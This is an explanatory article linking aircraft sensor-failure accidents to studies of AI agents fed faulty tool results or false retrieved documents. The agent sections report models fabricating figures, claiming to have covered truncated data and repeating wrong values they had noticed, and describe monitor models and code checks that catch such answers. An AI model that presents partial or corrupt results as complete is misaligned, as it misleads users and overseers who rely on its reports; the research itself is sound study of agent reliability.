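Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian accident investigators KNKT, states that the flight-control function MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty. MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots countered it.

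Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of this system, even though its safety depended on a quick response. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed guidance from the US regulator and assumed that pilots would react within three seconds. It classed a false activation as "major", which is less serious than "catastrophic". Under the fail-safe principle that ATSB describes, no single failure may have a catastrophic effect, so relying on one sensor was acceptable only if pilots could be counted on to correct its errors. The investigators found that this assumption was wrong, particularly once the activations repeated.

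The aircraft's previous crew had met similar problems and landed safely. They had felt the control column shake continuously, which warns of a stall, and had successfully used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser (the stabiliser is the small wing at the tail that MCAS moved). But they recorded neither the shaking nor their use of the checklist in the aircraft's log. According to the investigators' list of contributing factors, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, this left both the maintenance staff in Jakarta and the crew who flew the next morning without the information.

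After the crash, Boeing directed pilots to the same checklist, which cuts power to the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. By the time the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut the power in March 2019, the checklist could no longer easily recover the aircraft, and they could not move the stabiliser by hand. Once the power was back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

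Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* describes Boeing's redesign of MCAS, which now compares both sensors and activates only if they agree. It can respond to a false angle only once, and its push is limited so that the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

The redesigned MCAS does nothing when its two sensors disagree, because it cannot tell which one is right. Suppose each sensor is wrong on 1 flight in 1,000. MCAS would then be unavailable on about 1 flight in 500, but a false activation would require both sensors to fail in the same way. Boeing accepted that MCAS would more often fail to activate when needed, in exchange for far fewer false activations. This makes sense when pilots can usually avoid a stall without MCAS but may not survive a false activation.

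### The arithmetic of a three-sensor vote

With three sensors, a computer can outvote a faulty one and keep working. Suppose each sensor is wrong on a given flight with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote can fail when two or three are wrong. There are three possible pairs, each wrong with probability $p^2(1-p)$ while the third sensor is right, and all three are wrong with probability $p^3$. The total is

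$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If $p = 0.001$, this is about 3 flights in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single sensor. A system that takes the median does slightly better, because the correct reading is still in the middle if one false reading is too high and the other is too low.

If a common-cause fault also makes at least two sensors wrong in the same way, at a rate of $c = 0.0001$, the vote fails at least that often, however good the individual sensors are. The full failure rate is $c + (1-c)(3p^2 - 2p^3)$, or about 0.000103.

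| Arrangement | Failures per million flights, independent faults only | Failures per million flights, with the common-cause fault |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 103 |
| Majority of five | 0.01 | 100 |

The common-cause fault is one-tenth as likely as a fault in any one sensor, but it causes 97% of the three-sensor vote's failures. Adding two more sensors of the same kind would barely change the result. Engineers gain more by reducing $c$, for example by using sensors of different designs or keeping water and ice away from all the sensors.

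Designers can also overlook what their components share. On the A330, each flight computer had two channels that checked each other, with software from different teams. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the gap in the filter. The backup computers had the same gap. After the first pitch-down on Qantas 72, another computer took over from the faulted one and commanded the second pitch-down.

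### XL Airways 888T: two frozen sensors agree

On 27 November 2008, seven weeks after the Qantas accident, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France on a flight to check its systems. The lease required the flight because XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand. *Information Sheet I*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), states that the crew lost control while testing the stall protection. All seven people on board died.

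Three days before the flight of the Airbus A320 D-AXLA, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze in flight. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* reproduces the BEA's finding that the two vanes stuck almost simultaneously at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which are normal angles for cruising. The monitoring system gave no warning because the readings agreed. Sensor 3 still worked, but the aircraft's stall protection relied on the two frozen sensors.

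When Airbus designed the A330 and A340, it considered two simultaneous, similar errors and judged them "extremely improbable", a category for events rarer than one in a billion flight hours. The A320 has different software, but its accident shows how such an estimate can go wrong. Multiplying the failure rates of separate sensors gives a tiny number, but one careless rinse can make more than one sensor fail. The multiplication is valid only if the sensors fail independently.

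To test the protection, a crew slows the aircraft until the computers intervene. Airbus's programme scheduled this check at 14,000 feet. The crew of 888T, who had already rearranged their programme because air traffic control refused some manoeuvres, did it at about 3,000 feet. They waited for the computers to intervene, but the computers were unable to do so.

The cockpit display was misleading in the same way. It showed minimum speeds that the computers calculated from the frozen sensors. These minimums fell in proportion as the aircraft slowed, so it seemed to have a margin however slowly it flew. The minimum speeds printed in the check programme did not depend on the sensors and could have provided a check, but nobody read them out. When the captain asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand pilot answered only that they should continue until the protection activated. The aircraft passed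 107 knots, the lowest speed that a working system should have allowed, seven seconds before the stall warning sounded at 99 knots.

The crew had missed an earlier clue, the message CHECK GW (gross weight) on a screen that pilots use to manage the flight. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another from its take-off weight and the fuel it had burned. The message appeared because the frozen sensors made the two estimates diverge. Even if the crew had noticed it, they would have had to work out for themselves that the sensors were at fault, because the message mentioned only the weight.

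When sensor 3 finally triggered the stall warning, the captain applied full power and tried to lower the nose, as pilots learn to do. By then the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the airspeed readings diverged as the aircraft rolled and pitched, and the control system switched to a mode without automatic trim. A message to trim by hand appeared, but nobody reacted. The recordings end 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

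Two frozen sensors can also cause the opposite error. Pen Test Partners describe an incident on an Airbus A321 in which two sensors gave the same incorrect reading and the computers pushed the nose down when there was no danger of a stall. The crew had enough height to stop the descent and ask technicians on the ground for help. The technicians first suggested switching off air data unit 3 if necessary, but doing so changed nothing. After seeing each sensor's angle reading, they suggested that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen and that the crew switch off one or both of the corresponding units. The sensor that disagreed with the other two was giving the correct reading, though it was the natural one to suspect. The aircraft landed safely.

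### Air France 447: the computers hand over

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, lost its airspeed readings because ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure. One displayed speed fell from 274 knots to 52 within seconds. The computers detected that the readings were inconsistent, rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a control mode with fewer protections. Flight Safety Foundation describes this as the response the computers' designers intended.

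The automation correctly stopped relying on the faulty input. But the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable instruments, in a mode that would no longer prevent a stall. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) says the captain had left the cockpit before the trouble began, leaving two copilots at the controls. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings, and that neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

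The pilot at the controls mainly raised the nose. AirInsight, summarising the BEA's early findings, reports that the aircraft climbed to 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell for three and a half minutes. The speed displays disagreed for less than a minute, and the sensor fault ended long before the aircraft reached the sea. The crew never recovered from their first response to the fault, and all 228 people on board died.

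A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the crew did not act on it. They had reason to doubt their instruments, and the warning system was confusing. To reject bad data, it treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped while the plane was still deep in the stall, and it could start again when the pilots lowered the nose and the measured speed rose. This made lowering the nose look like a mistake, although it was the correct action.

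BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) lists among the contributing factors that the cockpit had no clear display of the airspeed inconsistencies the computers had identified. The pilots learned that the autopilot had disconnected, but had to work out the cause themselves. Crews on earlier flights had kept control after the same kind of fault, so such a handover can be safe, but that depends on whether the person taking over knows what has failed and has practised what to do next. The BEA's lead investigator, quoted by the News Tribune, thought only an experienced crew with a clear understanding of the situation could have stabilised the aircraft.

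Automation could keep the aircraft steady while the crew find the fault, instead of abruptly handing over control. The usual procedure for unreliable airspeed begins with setting a known nose angle and thrust, neither of which requires an airspeed reading. Automation could hold both briefly, but fixed settings would become unsafe if conditions changed.

### Cross-checks, limits and clear instructions

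After Qantas 72, Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added checks for readings that oscillate. It also reviewed how the flight computers processed other measurements and found further weaknesses. Earlier testing had missed the original weakness because engineers mainly tested faults they already knew about, and nobody had seen this pattern of spikes. The ATSB advised designers to test safety-critical functions with many different input values in every mode, especially when the system switches modes. It also suggested that comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch could have exposed the false reading. Such a check uses a different kind of measurement, so it can help even when identical sensors fail together, but it adds complexity, which can introduce new errors.

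No set of checks will catch every false reading, so it also matters how much control a false reading can exert. On the A330, the two nose-down corrections together could move the elevators by at most 10 degrees, and the fault detection would probably have disabled one correction after two pitch-downs. Close to the ground, brief spikes could not make either correction pitch the aircraft down. The ATSB concluded that the flaw was very unlikely to destroy the aircraft. MCAS originally lacked comparable protection against repeated commands, and the redesign added it.

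Pilots also need to know when the automation has changed what it is doing. After 888T, the BEA recommended that European regulators study better warnings for changes of control mode, or better training in recognising them. After Air France 447, it called for regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack. Writing about 888T, Albright also calls it strange that an aircraft so dependent on angle of attack does not treat it as something pilots fly by.

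More warnings would not necessarily have helped the Qantas crew, who received so many that they could not clear them or tell which mattered. The message that would have identified the faulty air data did not appear in time. Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure telling crews that when the related motion-data fault appears, they should also switch off that unit's air data. On 27 December 2008, another Qantas A330 developed the same spikes. Its crew followed the procedure and switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

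## Experiments that give agents wrong tool results

Researchers who study AI agents can make a tool fail or return wrong data on purpose, a method known as fault injection. Because they know the right answer, they can see whether the agent noticed the fault, what it did next and what it told the user.

### A broken calculator and a household robot

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with answers from a broken calculator. The calculator replaced a digit, added or removed digits, or reversed the sign, but its output looked normal.

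With no calculator and the best prompts, GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 90%. With the broken calculator's answer in the prompt, GPT-3.5 solved 23% and GPT-4 solved 76%. The models tended to copy the false answer and make up steps to support it. Part of the drop came from the prompt, since GPT-3.5 solved 46% with the broken calculator when it was told to reason step by step.

The researchers then added a warning that the tool could be wrong and asked the model to verify the output. Together with step-by-step reasoning, this raised GPT-3.5's score from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4, which had less room to improve, rose from 86% to 89%. In another version of the task, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer, which was right half the time. Similar prompts led the smaller models to reject many correct answers too, so part of the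 effect was to make them more suspicious in general.

The study also used ALFRED, a simulated home in which a robot carries out chores such as putting a cooked apple in the sink. The robot's object detector and movement planner both made mistakes without any tampering. If the detector mistook a tomato for an apple, the error carried over to the planner. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro used the robot's camera image to decide whether to accept each tool's output.

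The stronger models scored 57 and 64 on the planner when they reasoned step by step, and 55 and 64 with the warning added, on a scale where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. The warning had helped GPT-3.5 a lot with arithmetic, but it did almost nothing for these models when they judged a robot's surroundings. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but it can't easily work out from a picture whether a cupboard is within reach.

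### One fault in the middle of a task

Sun and colleagues asked their models to look at a single result, but an agent in ordinary use has to notice a fault while it is working on something else. Kraishan tested this in 1,920 trials, using 24 tasks in simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel-booking services and vehicle controls. The six models were a pair from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which deliberates before it answers, and a model that answers directly.

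In each trial with a fault, one tool call went wrong, usually early in the task. Three of the four types of fault were obvious, and the fourth was a plausible but wrong value. A separate language model was given the tool's result and the agent's next message, but not whether there had been a fault, and classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its classifications matched a human's in 86% of the 92 trials that both classified.

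| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A successful result, no fault | 306 | 26.8% |

The three loud faults all produced an error message, and their rates were within a point of each other. This was true even though the faults called for different responses, such as retrying after a timeout or making a new plan when a tool was missing.

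Kraishan also compared the state of the simulated service at the end of each trial with its state after a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Trials with a wrong value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, which is within that normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. This comparison can miss errors, because an agent that reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user leaves the account unchanged, so a test that inspects only the account would record a success.

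### How much a flag is worth

An agent can catch many faults because it is good at telling wrong results from right ones, or because it complains about most results. Signal detection theory separates skill from readiness to complain. Suppose that every tool result arouses some level of suspicion, and that the agent reports a problem when suspicion passes a threshold. For good results, the level varies along a bell curve. For faulty ones, it follows a curve of the same shape, further up the scale. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

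$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. An agent with a $d'$ of 0 cannot tell faulty results from good ones at all. Kraishan's rates give:

- for explicit errors, $z(0.913) - z(0.268) = 1.36 + 0.62$, or about 2.0;
- for plausible wrong values, $z(0.588) - z(0.268) = 0.22 + 0.62$, or about 0.8.

These figures are rough because they pool six models that differ in skill and in how readily they flag results. Still, a $d'$ of 0.8 is poor when faults are rare. Suppose 1 result in 100 is wrong but shows no error. Among 10,000 results, the agent would flag 59 of the 100 wrong ones and about 2,650 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be right.

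A stricter threshold would not solve this. With the same $d'$, if the agent flagged only 1% of good results, it would catch about 7% of the quiet faults, and about 14 in 15 of its flags would still be wrong.

However, some of the flags on fault-free runs may have been justified. The simulated services produce real errors of their own, such as a failed login. Kraishan's 26.8% excludes trials in which the chosen call failed this way, and agents correctly reported a problem in 90% of those trials. But even when the chosen call succeeds, an agent may mention a problem left over from an earlier call. If the true false-alarm rate were only 5%, about 11% of flags would be right.

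Ordinary code can do much better where it has a rule to apply. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) derived such rules from runs without faults, for example that a price is always positive or that one field always equals another. Its detector caught 79.6% of quiet faults and flagged 1.39% of good results, which is a $d'$ of about 3. If 1 result in 100 were wrong, about 37% of its flags would be right. Detection fell to about 46% on faults modelled on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen the types of rule. The detector caught most impossible values but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text.

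### Half the rows and a confident total

Kraishan measured whether agents noticed a fault, while Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford's *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* examined what agents finally told the user. Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and permissions, with nine types of fault and 2,100 faulted runs. They compared each final answer with the truth, and counted it as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. They counted it as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

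| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

In one run, an agent reading a sales table received only half the rows and reported a total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The agent added the rows it received correctly and invented no data, but it wrongly claimed to have covered all the rows.

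Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with truncated data of this kind. This was the highest rate for any fault, both overall and for each of the four agents. The real rate is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it could not shorten the output, for example because the output was a single row. Agents fabricated in only 6.1% of runs with a locked database. When the system denied permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure.

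Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of a tool's result affects fabrication by varying only that content and keeping the tool and the moment of failure the same. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in 19.8%, and a message that the data were unavailable in 16.0%. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in a quarter of the runs with partial data and in none with the explicit message. For the smallest Llama model, the rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

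An agent that queries a customer database may get an empty result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) counts it as fabrication when an agent reads missing data as zero or "none", because getting no answer about customers doesn't mean there are no customers.

Kaynar and colleagues found that, on lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. This is the opposite of what one would expect if agents fabricated because failed attempts had used up their budget. The researchers' explanation, which they call silent ingestion, is that the agent accepts the bad data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it.

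The retry figures alone are weak evidence for this. A truncated result doesn't visibly fail, so runs with truncated data automatically fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When access was denied, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The runs with truncated or garbled data are more direct evidence. In 554 of these 609 runs, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Repeating the call would not have helped much, because the test bed returned degraded data each time.

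### A second model that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a stronger language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Once an error has appeared, it reviews each of the agent's steps and can tell the agent to stop retrying or to look elsewhere. It also checks the final answer. In an early version, the monitor simply judged whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 blocked wrong answers and 39 blocked correct ones.

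The later version therefore gives most of the final check to ordinary code:

1. The code looks for the main values that the answer states. If there are none, it asks the agent to restate its result.
2. If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved, and vetoes the answer if the figures differ.
3. For other answers, the code vetoes the result if none of its main values appears in any tool output. The recalculation has to come before this step, because a correct total usually appears in no single output.
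4. For the cases that remain, the language model checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked.

After a veto, the agent receives a correction and may revise its answer once, so a mistaken veto doesn't necessarily lose a correct answer. With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth step, the code checks reduced fabrication to 13.4%. The benefit varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. The monitor also uses many model calls, averaging 6.4 per run, while the agent took 11 steps.

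The monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The code checking the $32,000 total would add up only the rows the agent received, get the same figure and approve the answer. In most of these runs, the monitor never intervened, because it starts only after an error and a truncated result contains none. Dip and colleagues compare the number of records in a list with the total number the service reports. This check could help here, but only if the fault hasn't changed the reported number as well.

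### Success on clean tests says little about faults

Three larger benchmarks show how much ordinary test scores overstate an agent's reliability. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) ran seven models on 15,456 short tasks. The models succeeded in 97.9% of cases when everything worked, 91.8% when the researchers disguised the tools' names and descriptions, 45.5% when they altered what a tool returned, and 14.2% when they removed part of the evidence.

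The last figure is hard to interpret because some of those tasks had become very hard or impossible. A person checked 60 of them and judged that the original answer was at least partly recoverable in 41. For the rest, a good agent should say that the evidence is missing, but the benchmark counts only the original answer as a success.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, added noise to existing tests of 24 models while trying to keep every task solvable. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, and unreliable tools did more harm than unclear or contradictory users. The researchers tuned the noise to do as much damage as possible to a strong model, so everyday faults would probably do less. Outright tool failures lowered scores more than incomplete results did. Kraishan similarly found that a missing tool changed a task's outcome but a wrong value mostly didn't. Agents fail to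 finish when a fault is obvious, but they can finish after a subtle one and report something false.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ToolMaze, in which many tasks have more than one route to the answer, so an agent that distrusts a result can often switch to another tool. Even with a warning in the prompt, nine models recovered from quiet faults 37 percentage points less often than from loud ones. Among the six open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success but only 5 in recovery. This trend rests on few models, but it suggests that agents may need training on injected faults as well as greater general ability.

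### Why a warning helped in some tests and not in others

The results don't fit the simplest explanation, that warnings worked on 2024 models and no longer work.

| Experiment | What the prompt added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, arithmetic | The tool may be wrong, so verify it | GPT-3.5 accuracy, 46% to 81% |
| Sun and colleagues, robot planner | The same | GPT-4o score, 57 to 55 |
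| Zhu and colleagues | Tools may fail, and how to recover | Gemini 3.1 Pro success after a temporary quiet fault, 7% to 43% |
| Kraishan | Check whether each result is what you expected | Wrong values noticed, 60.6% to 59.6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues, permission denied | Report missing data and never invent a value | Fabrication, 15% to 6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues, truncated data | The same | Fabrication, 38% to 40% |
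| Dip and colleagues | A checklist for inspecting results | Wrong answers, 74.0% to 72.3% |

A warning helped GPT-3.5 in 2024 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, but warnings also failed in both years. Whether the agent already has something that contradicts the bad result explains this better than the year does. In the arithmetic task, the model could do the sum itself. ToolMaze includes values that are obviously wrong, such as a negative number of items in stock. In the tests by Dip and colleagues, a service ignored one of the search conditions and returned an ordinary-looking count, so the agent couldn't have detected the error by reading the result. The best evidence comes from the study by Kaynar and colleagues, where, with the same models and prompt, the instruction reduced fabrication only when the agent could see that data were missing.

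Kraishan's result fits less well, since some of those wrong values were detectable, such as a fuel reading larger than the tank. The wording may have mattered, because the added line asked for a check without warning that tools might be faulty, and the standard prompt already told agents to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly. Kraishan also tested the added line on only one pair of models.

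The instructions that helped most in ToolMaze covered what to do next as well as what to look for. Panthi and Abdelfattah found similar evidence on the same benchmark. Their agents were already prompted to inspect unexpected outputs, and completed 10.9% of tasks with quiet faults. Completion rose to 28.1% when a detector attached a warning to the suspect result and listed other tools to try. Without the list of tools, the warning had no measurable effect.

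Zhu and colleagues used their longer prompt only in runs with a fault, so their figures don't show how often it would make an agent abandon a good result. When Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their detector on tasks without faults, it rescued five runs and spoiled five.

### Whether reasoning helps an agent notice

Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. The two studies measured different things, which is why reasoning can look harmful in the first and protective in the second.

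Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning between actions. Kraishan compared reasoning models with sibling models that could also write between actions but had no separate deliberation phase. It is quite possible that some reasoning helps and that a longer private deliberation phase adds little. Panthi and Abdelfattah found no benefit from extra deliberation on its own. Two DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 faulted tasks with a deliberation budget of 8,192 tokens (fragments of text), and the same number without it.

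The measures also differ. Kraishan's judge read what the agent said after the faulty result, so an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. A reasoning model may be more likely to doubt a result without saying so. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer. They found that reasoning did not change the share of correct answers but did help agents admit when they had no answer. Without reasoning, honest failures fell from 37.1% to about 29%, and fabrications replaced them.

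Kraishan's difference also comes mainly from one model family, Qwen3, where the gap was 16.6 points. For Claude the gap was 6.2 points and disappeared under another reasonable analysis, and for DeepSeek it was too small to distinguish from chance. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested two Qwen3 models on arithmetic with a program that returned wrong results. The larger model repeated the wrong number in 38% of cases without deliberation and 19% with it. For the smaller model, the rate fell from 52% to 39%. With deliberation, then, the Qwen3 models were misled less often in this test, although Qwen3 noticed less in Kraishan's study.

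Wang and colleagues agree with Kraishan, reporting that reasoning models were less robust in most scenarios because they built elaborate explanations around the noise. Their detailed scores are more mixed. In a customer-service test with unreliable tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 16 points with reasoning and 23 without. In a search test, Qwen3-Max lost 16 points with reasoning and 7 without. An experiment that graded both the private reasoning and the final answer of the same model would be more informative than another comparison of model families.

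### Agents that notice and report the number anyway

Several experiments suggest that agents often fail to act on a fault they have noticed. Yang and colleagues found reasoning traces in which the agent questioned a tool's result and even stated the right value, then gave the user the wrong one, rarely with a warning. They tested 14 models with the faulty arithmetic program. GPT-5.4 mini could solve 93% of the problems unaided, yet it repeated the wrong result on about half of those. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on 7%. The models were more likely to accept a wrong number if it had the right sign, and some of the 2024 models also caught a misplaced minus sign more easily than a wrong digit.

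Dip and colleagues examined the evidence of a fault separately from the agent's response to it. Agents had to count the catalogue records that met several conditions, and code tested each count with extra queries like those in the liver-sample example. Agents still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs where a judge given the query results flagged it. They did register the problem, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

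The agents apparently assumed that they had to give a number. Adding a sentence to the prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. The results varied widely by model, from no wrong answers for some to 59% for one. The added sentence made no difference when agents had no evidence of a fault. The most reliable method was to have the code withhold any count that failed the test, instead of leaving that decision to the agent. Only 1.7% of answers were then wrong, and agents did just as well on tasks without faults. However, they seldom recovered the right number and mostly reported that they couldn't determine it.

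An agent can also recognise that a tool is broken and keep using it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), seven agents answered questions with a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and went on to answer only one of them. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 (40%) right. Giving up after one useless result would also be a mistake, because one result is weak evidence against a source and a better query may fix the problem. But after five in a row, the agent had enough evidence to stop searching.

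### How the tested models compare with the newest

The two studies with the most detailed measurements used fairly weak models. Kraishan's panel included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and the agents in the study by Kaynar and colleagues ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V4. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, appears there only as the grader. ToolMaze covers GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the experiments tested a GPT-6 model or any other leading model of late 2026, so the exact detection and fabrication rates are not reliable estimates for those models.

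The closest tests give little sign that the problem was shrinking. Yang and colleagues gave altered search results to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and each adopted roughly half of the plausible false answers. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted the false answer 33% to 40% of the time. Dip and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models on the catalogue task. Without protection, 70.2% of their answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% for seven openly available models, some far smaller. To catch the fault, an agent would have had to send an extra query that nobody had asked for, about a result that looked normal.

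## Retrieved documents that contradict what a model remembers

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, leading models often adopted a false search result even when they had already answered correctly from memory. Search results reach a model through retrieval, in which software finds documents related to a question and places their text in the prompt. The model can then draw on both the documents and its memory, meaning whatever it can answer from training alone. When they disagree, the document may be wrong, or the memory may be wrong or out of date.

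A useful test has to include both false documents and true documents with information that is new to the model. Otherwise, a model could do well by always trusting its documents or always trusting its memory.

### ClashEval's graded errors

For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. They asked models each question without a document, then with a page that contained the answer, then with copies of that page in which they had changed the answer. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and altered names to three degrees, so that "Bob Green" might become Rob Greene, the invented Bilgorn Grevalle or the absurd Blob Lawnface.

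One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original page gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 45 mg when an altered page gave that dose, but stayed at 20 mg when the page gave 300 mg. In general, the further a document's value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it.

GPT-4o adopted a retrieved document's false answer 61% of the time when its own memory was right, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When only the document was right, both models followed it in 90% of cases. Models tended to follow the document less often when they were more confident, meaning that they gave a higher average probability to the words of their answer without a document. For each 10-point rise in that probability, they took the document's answer 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject.

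Wu and colleagues then tried a correction in which software measured the model's confidence with and without the document, ranked each score against others of its kind, and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Mistakes from following a false document fell from 30.4% of cases to 10.7%, but mistakes from rejecting a true one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The test gave false and true documents equal weight, though a normal search would return a much smaller share of false ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, then by these figures the correction is worthwhile only when more than about a quarter of the documents that contradict the model are false.

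### Newer models and more realistic searches

Earlier experiments reached opposite conclusions about whether models prefer memory or documents. In one, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. In another, models read a fluent passage supporting a false answer and followed it 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

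Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found both tendencies in GPT-5.2. When told to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge, the model scored 89.2% if the passage matched that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. When the model was told to use only the passage, its memory interfered, and accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that matched its knowledge. The plausible contradictions came from real sources on questions with more than one acceptable answer, so answers taken from them violated the instruction to ignore the passage but were not necessarily false.

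A model can also be bad at both halves of the task. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked seven models whether a claim was true. They counted a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time, then showed it evidence against that verdict.

| Model | Kept a confident, correct verdict against false evidence | Corrected a confident, wrong verdict given accurate evidence |
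|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% |

More accurate recall did not protect a model from altered evidence. Qwen3-32B had the most accurate recall of the seven models, with 88% of its verdicts correct without any evidence, but altered evidence cut that to 45%.

An agent that can run its own searches may still not check a false document against other sources. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory, and placed one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Several truthful articles contradicted the false one, and GPT-5 could make up to 100 rounds of searches and page views, but its average number of tool calls only rose from 6.5 to 6.6. A small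 group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

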